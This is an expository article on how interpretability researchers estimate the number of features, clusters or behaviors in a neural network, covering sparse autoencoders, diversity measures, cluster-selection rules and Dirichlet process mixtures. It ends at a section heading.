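# Estimating how many concepts, modes or behaviors a neural network represents when the number is not fixed in advance

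## Deciding what is to be counted

Estimating how many concepts a neural network represents is a problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on numerical weights, often billions of them. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training data. Developers don't specify which concepts the network will represent, so they have to examine a language model (a network trained to predict the next piece of a text) after training to learn whether it represents French or sarcasm. Most tools for doing this require the user to choose in advance either how many groups to sort things into or how many directions to search for. Various methods from statistics, ecology and machine learning are meant to estimate that number from the data instead. They don't all estimate the same quantity,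 so two of them can return 100 and 25 for the same layer of a network and both be correct.

### Activations, features and superposition

Each layer of a network computes a vector for every token (a word or a fragment of one). This vector, called the activation, is usually thousands of numbers long. The working assumption of most interpretability research is that properties of the input correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. A property represented this way is called a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the activation as a weighted sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $W_i$ is its direction. For a French text about tennis, the activation is roughly the French direction plus the tennis direction. The exact definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues considered three working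 definitions and leaned towards one without committing to it.

A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions because the features' directions don't have to be perpendicular. If they did, a layer with 1,000 dimensions could hold at most 1,000 features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an inner product of −1/2. When only one feature is active, with strength $t$, the readings along the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into $t, 0, 0$, so two dimensions can represent any one of the three features with no error. The scheme fails when all three are active at equal strength, because their vectors then add up to zero, the same result as when no feature is active.

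A layer can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. This works as long as the features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active on any one input. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when all five were constantly active, and began to store more once the features were sparse. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), in theory the number of features that a layer can store and read out grows exponentially with its width, so the count is hard to estimate from the width alone.

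### Sparse autoencoders

Classical methods such as principal component analysis return at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions, which is too few if superposition is common. The usual tool for finding more is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE: a second, much simpler network, trained to rebuild the activations of the first from a few active entries of a long list. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model of that year. Their SAE has an encoder, which computes a strength for each of $F$ entries from the activation $\mathbf{x}$:

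$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i}\cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

A decoder then adds up the directions that belong to the active entries:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{i}$$

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{i}\|_2$$

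The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other term penalizes each active entry in proportion to its strength, which pushes most strengths to zero; $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty includes the length of the decoder direction because training could otherwise make the penalty vanish by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without changing the reconstruction. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest entries. The average number of active entries per input is called L0. It was below 300 in the Claude SAEs.

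Templeton and colleagues call the entries features. Shi and colleagues call them latents because whether an entry matches a feature of the model is the question to be answered, and their term is safer here. The length of the list, $F$, is the dictionary size, and whoever trains the SAE chooses it beforehand. k-means, the standard clustering algorithm, likewise requires the number of clusters as an input.

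The Claude experiment shows that dictionary size can be far from a count of features. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In the largest, roughly 65% of the latents were never active over a sample of ten million tokens, so the dictionary looks far too large. But the team found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, even though the model could list all of them when asked, which suggests that many features were still missing. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) believe that a true list of features exists, but in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* they treat its length as unknown and "likely very large".

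### One layer, several correct counts

Suppose a layer records only a text's language, out of 20, and its topic, out of 5. Each language and each topic has its own direction, all 25 directions are perpendicular and of length 1, and there is no noise. Every text has exactly one language and one topic (a one-hot code), and all combinations occur. The activation for a text in language $i$ on topic $j$ is then $\mathbf{l}_i + \mathbf{t}_j$. How many things does the layer represent?

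There are 20 × 5 = 100 possible activations, each a separate point, so a perfect clustering algorithm would find 100 clusters.

The layer has 25 features. Broderick, Jordan and Pitman (2012), in *Cluster and Feature Modeling from Combinatorial Stochastic Processes*, formally distinguish a clustering, which puts each item in exactly one group, from a feature model, which lets an item belong to any finite number of groups, as a photograph may show several animals. Adding a property therefore multiplies the number of clusters but only adds to the number of features. With a third property that takes ten values, the layer would have 1,000 clusters but only 35 features.

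It has 23 linear dimensions. The 20 language strengths always sum to 1, so the last follows from the other 19, and likewise only 4 of the 5 topic strengths are free. Principal component analysis, which subtracts the average activation and then looks for perpendicular directions of variation, would find 19 + 4 = 23 of them. (Skip the subtraction and the answer is 24, a reminder of how much hangs on small conventions.)

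Intrinsic dimension is the number of continuous coordinates needed to describe a set of points locally. It is 0 for a set of isolated points, because there is no small step from one point to another.

Real layers can mix these cases. Shi and colleagues describe work by Engels and others, who found the months of the year arranged in a circle in the activations of a small language model. The circle contains twelve months and spans two linear dimensions, but a single coordinate gives the position around it. Researchers still dispute whether such a model has twelve month features or a single circular one, because compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features into a layer can produce much the same circle.

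An SAE does not resolve the ambiguity in the language-and-topic layer. With 25 latents, one for each language and each topic, every text needs two active latents of strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$, ignoring the bias. With 100 latents, one for each combination, every text needs a single latent of strength $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the one with 100 latents has the lower loss, even though 25 directions generated the data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give the example of three colors and three shapes, which a small SAE may learn as six latents and a large one as nine combinations. They conclude that choosing the dictionary size is subjective.

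None of these counts gives the number of behaviors, the repeatable ways a model responds to a class of inputs. Suppose a model containing this layer refuses to discuss one topic in one language and answers everything else. At a coarse level, it has two behaviors. The points would be arranged the same way if the model refused nothing, because the refusal depends on what later layers do with them. Templeton and colleagues similarly warn, when discussing the latents they found for deception, that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different.

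Shi and colleagues list "How many features does a model have?" among the questions that need reformulating before anyone can answer them. They distinguish the number of features a layer can represent, the number that can be read out jointly, the number a network can compute, and the dictionary size, which is a training choice.

### Richness and effective number

Even after the kinds are fixed, there are two common ways to count them. Richness is the number of distinct kinds. The effective number also takes their shares into account. If kind $s$ has share $p_s$, the Shannon entropy is $H = -\sum_s p_s \ln p_s$, and the effective number is $\exp(H)$. This measure comes from ecology. *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition* explains that a community with an effective number of $u$ is as diverse as an idealized one with $u$ equally common species.

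For 100 equally common clusters, the effective number is 100, the same as the richness. If 90% of the texts are in English, the other 19 languages share the rest equally, and topics are still evenly spread, the richness stays at 100. But the effective number of languages drops to 1.86, and the effective number of clusters drops to 1.86 × 5, or about 9.3.

The gap between richness and the effective number is much wider when some kinds are very rare. Suppose a model's outputs fall into one mode (a distinct kind of output) 99% of the time and into each of 100 other modes 0.01% of the time. The common mode contributes about 0.010 to the entropy, and the hundred rare ones together contribute about 0.092. This gives $H \approx 0.102$ and an effective number of $\exp(H) \approx 1.11$, while the richness is 101. If the hundred rare modes were replaced by a thousand, each a tenth as common, the richness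 would rise to 1,001 but the effective number only to 1.13.

Both measures belong to one family, the Hill numbers, which *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) sets out as

$$D_q = \left(\sum_s p_s^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

Order $q=0$ gives the richness, and the limit at $q=1$ gives $\exp(H)$. Larger values of $q$ put even more weight on the dominant kinds. At $q=2$, the effective number for the 101 modes is 1.02.

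This matters to anyone searching for rare modes. An effective number close to 1 is good evidence that a model nearly always does the same sort of thing, but hardly any evidence that it never does something else, since a value of 1.11 is compatible with a hundred other modes. Richness is the relevant quantity, but a mode has to be seen before it can be counted. A thousand samples from this model would turn up nine or ten of the rare modes on average. The probability that the next sample belongs to a mode nobody has seen yet is called the missing mass, and estimating it is a separate problem.

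Hill numbers also treat all kinds as equally different from one another. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) lists this as a shortcoming, because two nearly identical species add as much diversity as two unrelated ones. The measure defined in *The Vendi Score* (2022) avoids this by applying the same entropy formula to a table of similarities between items. Whoever supplies the similarities still decides how alike two items must be to count as nearly one.

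### Is "dog" one concept or many?

Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, points out that a data set of organisms may show clusters at the level of genera, species or subspecies, and that the researcher has to specify how much similarity within a group and how much separation between groups a species requires. Hennig concludes that "true" clusters exist only relative to an aim. No algorithm can supply that aim, but the clusters are not arbitrary, because the data fit some groupings better than others.

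In an SAE, the dictionary size sets the resolution. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Researchers call this feature splitting. A larger dictionary can also add new information. The two larger ones had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart in the smallest. But some of the added latents may correspond to nothing in the data. Shi and colleagues cite a test by Makelov and others on points drawn from two round clouds in 100 dimensions, where a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents reached a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that this kind of training inevitably splits hierarchies. If so, finding latents for twelve dog breeds but none for dogs in general in a large SAE is weak evidence that the network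 has no general concept of dogs.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg are more optimistic. They prove that if activations are sparse sums of features, then under certain conditions the list of features is unique, and any shorter list that describes the activations exactly must use at least twice as many entries for some inputs. On their account, "dog" and "terrier" can both be on the list, and a large enough SAE should recover both. One of the conditions is that features occur in every combination and with enough variation in strength. The language-and-topic layer doesn't meet this condition, because no text there has two languages and every strength is exactly 1. That is why a dictionary of 100 combinations could describe it with so few entries per input. Real text is surely more varied than that, but whether it is varied enough is an empirical question.

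### Which inputs?

A count also depends on the inputs given to the network. With the same weights but only English inputs, the language-and-topic layer has 5 clusters and 4 linear dimensions. The English direction is then constant, so it becomes part of the average and doesn't count as a dimension.

The concepts an SAE finds depend on the text used to train it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that SAEs trained on news headlines have latents for cats and Hollywood, while SAEs trained on speeches in the US Congress have latents for postal reform and the debt ceiling. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained SAEs on five different collections of text and found that any two of them shared between 26% and 59% of their features. How often a concept appears also matters. Templeton and colleagues estimate that an SAE would need something like a billion working latents before it had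 one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. They could not tell how much this depends on the SAE's training text and how much on the model's, because the two were so similar.

### Choosing a quantity

Which quantity to count depends on the question, and any count means little without the resolution and inputs used to obtain it. The last column gives the count for the layer with 20 languages and 5 topics.

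| Question | Quantity | Example layer |
|---|---|---|
| Into how many separate groups do activations or outputs fall? | Clusters | 100 |
| How many properties combine to make up the activations? | Features | 25 |
| How many perpendicular directions does the variation take up? | Linear dimensions | 23 |
| In how many ways can an activation change gradually? | Intrinsic dimension | 0 |
| How varied are typical inputs or outputs? | Effective number | 100 if all combinations are equally common; 9.3 if 90% of texts are English |
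| How many kinds are there, however rare? | Richness, with an estimate of what is still unseen | 100 |
| How many different things does the model do? | Behaviors | Depends on the later layers |

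## Clustering activations or outputs and letting the data choose the number of clusters

The most direct way to estimate how many kinds of activations or outputs there are is to cluster them and count the clusters. K-means needs the number of clusters, K, in advance, so analysts either run it for many values of K and score the results, or use an algorithm that takes a different setting, such as the minimum cluster size, and returns K.

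### The procedure

The analyst first chooses the items to cluster, which might be prompts, single tokens, sentences from a model's reasoning or finished answers. Each item needs a representation, usually a vector. Activations are already vectors. For texts, analysts usually use an embedding, a vector from a separate model trained to give similar texts similar vectors.

How the data is represented limits which groups clustering can find. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Shaphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a language model to add three-digit numbers and recorded how its error on each example changed during training. When they clustered these error curves, the clusters matched digit positions. They then split each curve into parts, one for each of several directions in which the model's weights had moved, and clustered the parts. These clusters also matched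 the skill of carrying a digit, which clustering the whole curves had not revealed.

The next step is to choose a distance between items. Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors, and Jaccard distance compares two sets by the share of members they have in common. Many pipelines first reduce the vectors to between 20 and a few hundred dimensions, because distances in very high-dimensional spaces tend to be nearly equal.

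The analyst clusters the items and selects K only after that. Finally, the analyst checks stability by repeating the analysis with random subsamples, other settings and another algorithm to see whether the same groups appear.

### Five rules for choosing K

Take six points on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12. k-means places K centers so as to minimize the total squared distance from each point to the center of its cluster:

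$$W_K=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i\in C_k}\|x_i-\mu_k\|^2$$

Here $C_k$ is the $k$th cluster and $\mu_k$ is its center. $W_K$ is 154 with one cluster, 4 with two, 2.5 with three and 0 with six. If the centers are placed optimally, adding a cluster never increases $W_K$, so minimizing it over $K$ would always end with one cluster per point. A selection rule has to offset this advantage of larger $K$.

The silhouette compares an item's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the next one. If $a$ is its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, its score is

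$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The analyst picks the K with the highest average score. For the six points, the average is 0.87 with two clusters and 0.51 with three. The rule favors compact, well-separated clusters and can give a low score to a real cluster that is long or curved. It also can't return K = 1, because $b$ requires a second cluster.

The gap statistic compares $W_K$ with what the same algorithm achieves on data without clusters. The analyst generates $B$ reference data sets, usually by scattering points uniformly over the range of the real data, and computes

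$$\text{Gap}(K)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log W_K^{(b)}-\log W_K$$

The standard rule chooses the smallest K for which $\text{Gap}(K)\ge \text{Gap}(K+1)-s_{K+1}$, where $s_{K+1}$ allows for random variation among the reference sets. If many points lie evenly along a line, going from one cluster to two divides $W$ by about 4, and going from two to three divides it by a further 2.25. For the six points these factors are 38.5 and 1.6, so the gap peaks at two. An advantage of this rule is that it can return a single cluster. However, data without clusters need not be uniform, and a single curved or uneven cloud can look clustered compared with a uniform scatter.

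The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, needs a mixture model. This is the assumption that each item comes from one of K probability distributions, called components, which all belong to a family chosen in advance. For each K, the analyst finds the parameters that make the data most probable and computes

$$\text{BIC}=m\ln n-2\ln\hat{L}$$

where $n$ is the number of items, $m$ is the number of free parameters and $\hat{L}$ is the likelihood of the data under the best fit. The lowest BIC wins. With normal distributions of equal width, the six points give a BIC of 40.1 for one component and 30.1 for two. A third component hardly improves the fit but adds two parameters, so the BIC rises again. (The formula also has an interpretation as a description length, and Dirichlet process mixtures avoid comparing separate values of K. Later sections cover both.)

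BIC gives the correct number of groups only if the groups have the shape of the chosen family of distributions. Two or three normal distributions fit a lopsided group better than one does, and with enough data the better fit outweighs the penalty for extra parameters. K is then the number of normal distributions needed to approximate the group's shape, and it tends to grow with the sample size.

To use the spectral eigengap, the analyst builds a graph that links each item to its $k$ nearest neighbors, then records the link weights in a matrix $A$ and each item's total link weight in a diagonal matrix $D$. The number of zero eigenvalues of $L=D-A$ (many analysts use a normalized version) equals the number of disconnected pieces in the graph. Linking each of the six points to its two nearest neighbors gives two separate triangles, with eigenvalues 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Adding a weak link of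 weight 0.1 between the triangles raises the second eigenvalue only to about 0.06. The analyst sorts the eigenvalues and takes the number before the largest jump as the number of clusters, which is two here. The clusters can have any shape, provided few links run between them. But the eigenvalues of real data often rise gradually, with no clear jump, and the answer can change with $k$.

HDBSCAN is a density-based algorithm that treats a cluster as a crowded region surrounded by emptier space. It first lengthens distances in sparse areas by replacing the distance between two items with the largest of their actual distance and each item's distance to its k-th nearest neighbor, where the setting min_samples determines k. It then links all items closer than some threshold and lowers the threshold, so that one large group breaks into smaller ones. Pieces with fewer members than min_cluster_size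 don't count as clusters. HDBSCAN keeps the pieces that persist over the widest range of thresholds, giving more weight to larger ones, and labels the remaining items noise. With min_cluster_size set to three, the six points form two clusters. With it set to four, neither triple is large enough, and the usual implementation labels all six points noise.

### The two clusters of the "Artificial Hivemind"

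All five rules can agree on six tidy points, but they agree much less on real data, as a dispute about language models shows. In 2025 Jiang and others argued that models answer open-ended questions so similarly that they form an "Artificial Hivemind". In their best-known example, they asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor involving time, and reported that the answers formed just two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

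In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) checked this with BIC, HDBSCAN and the eigengap. They asked each of 15 mostly newer models for 50 metaphors on each of 12 topics, which gave 750 answers per topic, and used the same embedding model as Jiang and others to embed the answers.

The original evidence was a plot of the embeddings on their first two principal components. In the new data, those two components explained only 25% to 41% of the variance, and it took 60 to 110 components to reach 90%. Groups that overlap in such a plot may be well separated in the full space, so the plot can't establish how many clusters there are. The number of components needed isn't evidence of many clusters either, since embeddings of ordinary text usually spread their variance over many dimensions.

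Schaeffer and colleagues therefore clustered the embeddings in 128 dimensions. They also obtained 2,150 answers about time from Jiang and colleagues. These answers came from 43 models, while the picture was based on 25.

| Rule | New data, range over 12 topics | New data, time only | Original authors' data, 2,150 answers | Original authors' data, samples of 750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model with BIC | 22–41 | 31 | 42 | 16–18 |
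| HDBSCAN | 6–17 | 11 | 5 | 2–3 |
| Eigengap | 4–23 | 14 | 4 | 1–3 |

On the new data, all three rules give a K above two for every topic, but they don't agree on a more precise number. On the original data, all three also give more than two clusters for the full set at the standard settings, but some coarser settings of HDBSCAN and the eigengap give exactly two, and in samples of 750 answers both rules give three or fewer. Only BIC's estimates are never close to two. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the low counts to neighboring clusters merging in the embeddings, and deny that the answers contain only two ideas. They are probably right, but the support for this comes from reading the answers, since the cluster counts alone can't establish it.

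There are also good reasons not to take the BIC counts literally. The components are von Mises–Fisher distributions, which describe directions much as round normal distributions describe positions. In 128 dimensions, each component takes 127 numbers for its average direction, one for how tightly it concentrates around that direction, and one for its share of the data. With 750 answers, these 129 parameters add about 854 to the BIC, so an extra component has to improve the fit substantially to lower the BIC. But at K = 31, there are only about 24 answers per component to estimate its parameters. The minimum was also poorly defined, and the data barely distinguished between 32 clusters and twice as many. In a check with 650 answers, K = 32, K = 66 and K = 67 had BIC values within 1,200 of one another, which is less than the penalty for two extra components.

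HDBSCAN's counts depended heavily on the minimum cluster size. Schaeffer and colleagues varied its two settings over 11,760 runs. With min_samples at 1, the median count over the 12 topics was 32.5 for a minimum size of 5, 15.5 for 10, 8.5 for 20 and 4 for 50. The count fell almost in inverse proportion to the minimum size, with the product of the two staying between 155 and 200. If the answers fell into a definite number of sizable groups, the count should level off over some range of settings. The finding of more than two clusters held up better, since only 11% of the runs gave two or fewer, mostly at coarse settings.

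### Reading the answers instead

Since the claim was about ideas, Schaeffer and colleagues also tested it without embeddings. They had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read nearly all the answers and record what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. These shares add up to more than 100% because some answers contained several comparisons. The model recorded 37 different comparisons, with an effective number of 6.23.

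Much of this variety came from five models that often replied with a list of metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 answers that offered only one metaphor, river's share was 85.1%, only 11 comparisons remained, and the effective number fell to 1.86. Although close to two, this value does not support the original claim, because it results from one dominant metaphor and several rare ones, much as 20 languages with 90% of texts in English gave 1.86 in the earlier example. The second most common metaphor, the pickpocket, had a share of 5.2%. In the original paper's data, river appeared in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in 3.3%. So the models do repeat themselves a great deal, but there is no second main cluster.

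The labels also help interpret the cluster counts. HDBSCAN found 11 clusters for time, and the single-metaphor answers contained 11 comparisons, but the match is a coincidence. Seven of those comparisons appeared in only 14 single-metaphor answers combined, and a cluster needed at least 15 members. The answers that compared time to a river used the comparison to make 49 distinct claims about time. Some of the 31 mixture components may follow these finer differences, and others may follow writing style.

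The number of categories found by labeling also depends on how finely they are divided. Counting oceans and tides as rivers, for example, would give a lower number. The labeling model could add categories but not merge them while it read, and a later pass reduced 42 categories to 37. Another instance of a language model labeled 100 of the answers without seeing the categories. Once synonyms were matched, the main comparison it identified was among the recorded ones in all 100 cases. This is good evidence that the labeling is consistent, but it can't show that 37 is the right level of detail.

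### The 20-language test

Nobody knows the true number of metaphors for time, so the dispute can't show which rule is best. Data with known labels offer a better test. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) generated 500 prompts in each of 20 languages and represented each prompt by its SAE activations at layer 0 of one of Google's Gemma 2 models. They linked each prompt to its nearest neighbors and ran the Leiden algorithm, which looks for groups with unusually many internal links. Leiden doesn't take the number of clusters, K, as an input, but it has a resolution setting, and higher values give more and smaller groups.

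They scored the result with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which measures how often, across all pairs of prompts, the clusters and the language labels agree on whether the two prompts belong together. The index corrects for agreement expected by chance, so a random grouping scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

| Method | ARI (agreement with languages) | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbor graph with Leiden | 0.315 | 0.005 |
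| Agglomerative clustering (repeated merging of close clusters) | 0.130 | 0.078 |
| k-means | 0.118 | 0.112 |
| Random groups | 0.000 | −0.042 |

The graph method did much better than k-means, although 0.315 is still far from 1. More worryingly, the three real methods rank in the opposite order by silhouette, so an analyst who had no labels and relied on it would have picked k-means, the worst of them. The order probably reverses because k-means and the silhouette both favor compact clusters, which these languages didn't form.

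In a related experiment, the graph method produced far too many clusters. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tested it on 17 languages, with 200 prompts each, using 18 combinations of settings. It produced between 185 and 396 clusters, with an ARI between 0.016 and 0.031. They attribute the low scores to the smaller data set.

Most of the grouping in these clusters must reflect something other than language, perhaps topic or format, or nothing of interest. Another reported score, normalized mutual information, measures how much information the clusters and the language labels give about each other, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the 271 clusters found at the default settings were finer divisions of the languages, such as French questions and French recipes, each would contain a single language and the score would be at least 0.67. It was 0.167.

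The experiment also shows that a clustering can pass a stability check and still be inaccurate. Normalized mutual information stayed between 0.151 and 0.175 across all 18 combinations, which Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe as robust, but values this low mean that the clusters matched the languages poorly every time. The clusters' silhouettes, from 0.29 to 0.43, were far higher than the 0.005 of the much more accurate clustering in the 20-language test.

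### Clustering examples by how the model processes them

Researchers can also cluster examples by which connections the network uses, instead of by its activations. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular task. Researchers usually search for circuits by averaging over many examples of a task, which gives a single circuit even if the network handles some examples differently. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, added a clustering step before the search. For each example, they estimated how much every connection contributed to the model's answer and kept the strongest connections that together accounted for 99% of the total. They reduced these records to 20 dimensions, ran k-means and chose the number of clusters with the gap statistic.

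To test this, they mixed about 1,000 examples from several tasks and ran the algorithm without the task labels. The tasks included adding numbers, continuing a repeated sequence, and working out who received something in a sentence about two people. The mixture had two tasks for GPT-2 Small, three for Qwen2.5-7B and four for Llama-3.1-8B. On all three models, every cluster contained examples from only one task.

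This separation is impressive, but it is weak evidence for the choice of K. The gap statistic gave 7, 7 and 11 clusters for the mixtures of two, three and four tasks, and splitting one task into four clusters doesn't lower their purity. Rai and colleagues had built the mixtures from 6, 8 and 13 variants of the tasks, such as sentences with two people or three, and K didn't match those numbers either. K also depended on the algorithm. On the same GPT-2 data, the gap statistic gave 6 clusters with agglomerative clustering, 7 with k-means and 12 with a method that repeatedly splits clusters in two.

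The circuits give better evidence that the boundary between tasks is real. On GPT-2, circuits from the sequence clusters reproduced the model's behavior well on sequence examples and hardly at all on almost all the sentence examples. Circuits from the sentence clusters did the reverse. When Rai and colleagues divided the examples at random into groups of the same sizes, the circuits worked about equally well on both tasks. So the clusters reflected a difference in how the model computes its answers, which a score based only on distances could not have shown.

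The gap statistic did not give the correct K within a single task. When a mixture contained two or three variants, it gave a median of 10 clusters and scattered each variant's examples across them. Rai and colleagues therefore set K to the true number of variants for these tests, and they acknowledge that the results show what clustering can recover when K is already correct.

With that help, the procedure separated the variants fairly well in the clearest cases, seven pairs in which neither variant's circuit worked properly on the other. Between 87% and 100% of the examples in these pairs fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. For the remaining pairs, circuits from the clusters weren't consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. Some of those variants may share a mechanism, in which case there was nothing to separate. But the search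 for K started at 2, so the procedure could not have reported a single group.

### What a fixed K can hide

k-means always returns the number of clusters requested and gives every item a place in one. It will divide a featureless cloud into five regions as readily as it finds five real groups, and the list of clusters looks much the same in both cases. HDBSCAN can at least leave items out.

Schaeffer and colleagues ran into this difference in another part of their study, where they measured how similar two answers are when they express different ideas. To do this, they had to group the answers to each of 50 prompts. HDBSCAN gave usable clusters for only 16 prompts. For the other 34, it found fewer than three clusters or more than ten, or it labeled over half the answers noise, so they used spectral clustering with K = 5 instead. Using three or eight clusters changed the typical similarity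 only slightly, from 0.715 to 0.728. But because they set K themselves for those 34 prompts, the number of clusters can't be used to estimate how many kinds of answer each prompt had.

Clusters can be useful without being separate kinds. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied a language model that had to cross a small grid with a key and a locked door. They clustered the 153,622 sentences of its reasoning by their average activations. They also located the point in each decision after which the model's preferred move no longer changed. One cluster accounted for 14.0% of the sentences at that point, compared with 5.9% of sentences at similar positions in the same decisions. This suggests that the activations change as the model settles on a move. It doesn't show that the cluster is a distinct state, because if activations varied continuously,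 some arbitrary slices of their range would also be more common at that point.

An easy precaution is to run HDBSCAN alongside any method with a fixed K and report how many items it labels noise. A large share of noise suggests that most items don't belong to clear groups at the chosen settings. The noise can still contain distinctive answers that are too rare to form a cluster. With 750 answers and a minimum cluster size of 15, this applies to any kind of answer that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the metaphors about time, 23 of the 37 comparisons appeared in fewer than seven answers each. Someone looking for rare behaviors therefore has to search the noise as well as the clusters.

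## Nonparametric Bayes: models with no upper limit on the number of parts

BIC compares separate fits with different numbers of clusters and picks one. Bayesian statistics instead treats the number of clusters as unknown and gives it a probability distribution. The analyst starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each grouping is before the data are seen. Combining the prior with the likelihood, the probability of the data under each grouping, gives the posterior, which might assign 50% probability to two clusters and 38% to three. A nonparametric prior sets no upper limit on the number of clusters, so new data can always add one.

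### The Chinese restaurant process

The standard prior of this kind for clusters is the Dirichlet process. Statisticians usually explain it with a restaurant that has infinitely many tables. Customers (the items) come in one at a time, and each either joins an occupied table (a cluster) or starts a new one. Item $n$ does so with these probabilities:

$$P(\text{join cluster } c)=\frac{|c|}{n-1+\alpha},\qquad P(\text{start a new cluster})=\frac{\alpha}{n-1+\alpha}$$

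Here $|c|$ is the number of items already in the cluster, and $\alpha$ is a setting called the concentration. Suppose $\alpha=1$ and the first three items form a cluster of two and a cluster of one. The fourth item then joins the larger cluster with probability 1/2, joins the smaller one with probability 1/4 and starts a new cluster with probability 1/4. Because new items are more likely to join larger clusters, the process tends to produce a few large clusters and many small ones.

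The order of arrival doesn't affect the probability of the final grouping. For $n$ items in $t$ clusters, it is

$$P=\frac{\alpha^t}{\alpha(\alpha+1)\cdots(\alpha+n-1)}\prod_{c}(|c|-1)!$$

Stick-breaking describes the same process through the shares of the clusters. Take a stick of length 1 and break off a random fraction $B_1$, drawn from a Beta(1, $\alpha$) distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and has mean $1/(1+\alpha)$. Break a fraction $B_2$ off what remains, and continue forever. The pieces have lengths

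$$\pi_i=B_i\prod_{j<i}(1-B_j)$$

With $\alpha=1$, the average lengths of the pieces are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The length of each piece is the share of one component in a mixture model. In a Dirichlet process mixture of normal distributions, for example, each component has its own mean, drawn from a prior on means.

Miller and Harrison (2015), in *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components*, distinguish components from clusters, which are groups of data points that come from the same component. A Dirichlet process mixture has infinitely many components by assumption, so only the number of clusters can be estimated from data. This is the number of components that have produced at least one data point.

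### One pass of a Gibbs sampler

Ten items already have 115,975 possible groupings, so analysts usually sample from the posterior instead of calculating it exactly. A Gibbs sampler does this by reassigning one item at a time. Let $m(x_c)$ be the likelihood of the items in cluster $c$, averaged over all possible parameters of the component. The sampler starts with everything in one cluster, and a pass consists of these steps for each item $j$:

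1. Remove $j$ from its cluster, and delete the cluster if it is now empty.
2. Give each remaining cluster the weight $|c|\,m(x_{c\cup j})/m(x_c)$, its size times how well $j$ fits the items in it.
3. Give a new cluster the weight $\alpha\, m(x_j)$.
4. Divide the weights by their sum and place $j$ at random with the resulting probabilities.

In this example, the six points from the previous section, 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, start in one cluster. The components are normal with variance 1, their means have a normal prior with mean 6 and variance 25, and $\alpha=1$. When the sampler removes 0, the cluster of the other five points gets a weight of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ and a new cluster gets 0.039, so 0 almost certainly starts its own cluster. Then 1 joins it with probability 84% (the weights are 0.245 for joining and 0.048 for a new cluster). If 1 joins, 2 joins the pair with probability 86%. That leaves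 10, 11 and 12 together. The sampler removes each in turn, and they return to the other two with probabilities 86%, 93% and 88% respectively, provided the ones before them returned.

The analyst runs thousands of passes, discards the early ones and records the number of clusters after each of the rest. With only six points, the posterior can also be calculated directly:

| Concentration | 2 clusters | 3 clusters | 4 clusters | 5 or 6 clusters |
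|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92.7% | 7.1% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 49.9% | 38.2% | 10.6% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 11.5% | 32.0% | 55.0% |

The result depends heavily on $\alpha$, even though the points fall into two obvious groups. With a Dirichlet process mixture, the analyst doesn't have to choose K but still has to choose the concentration $\alpha$ or a prior for it.

### The Indian buffet process

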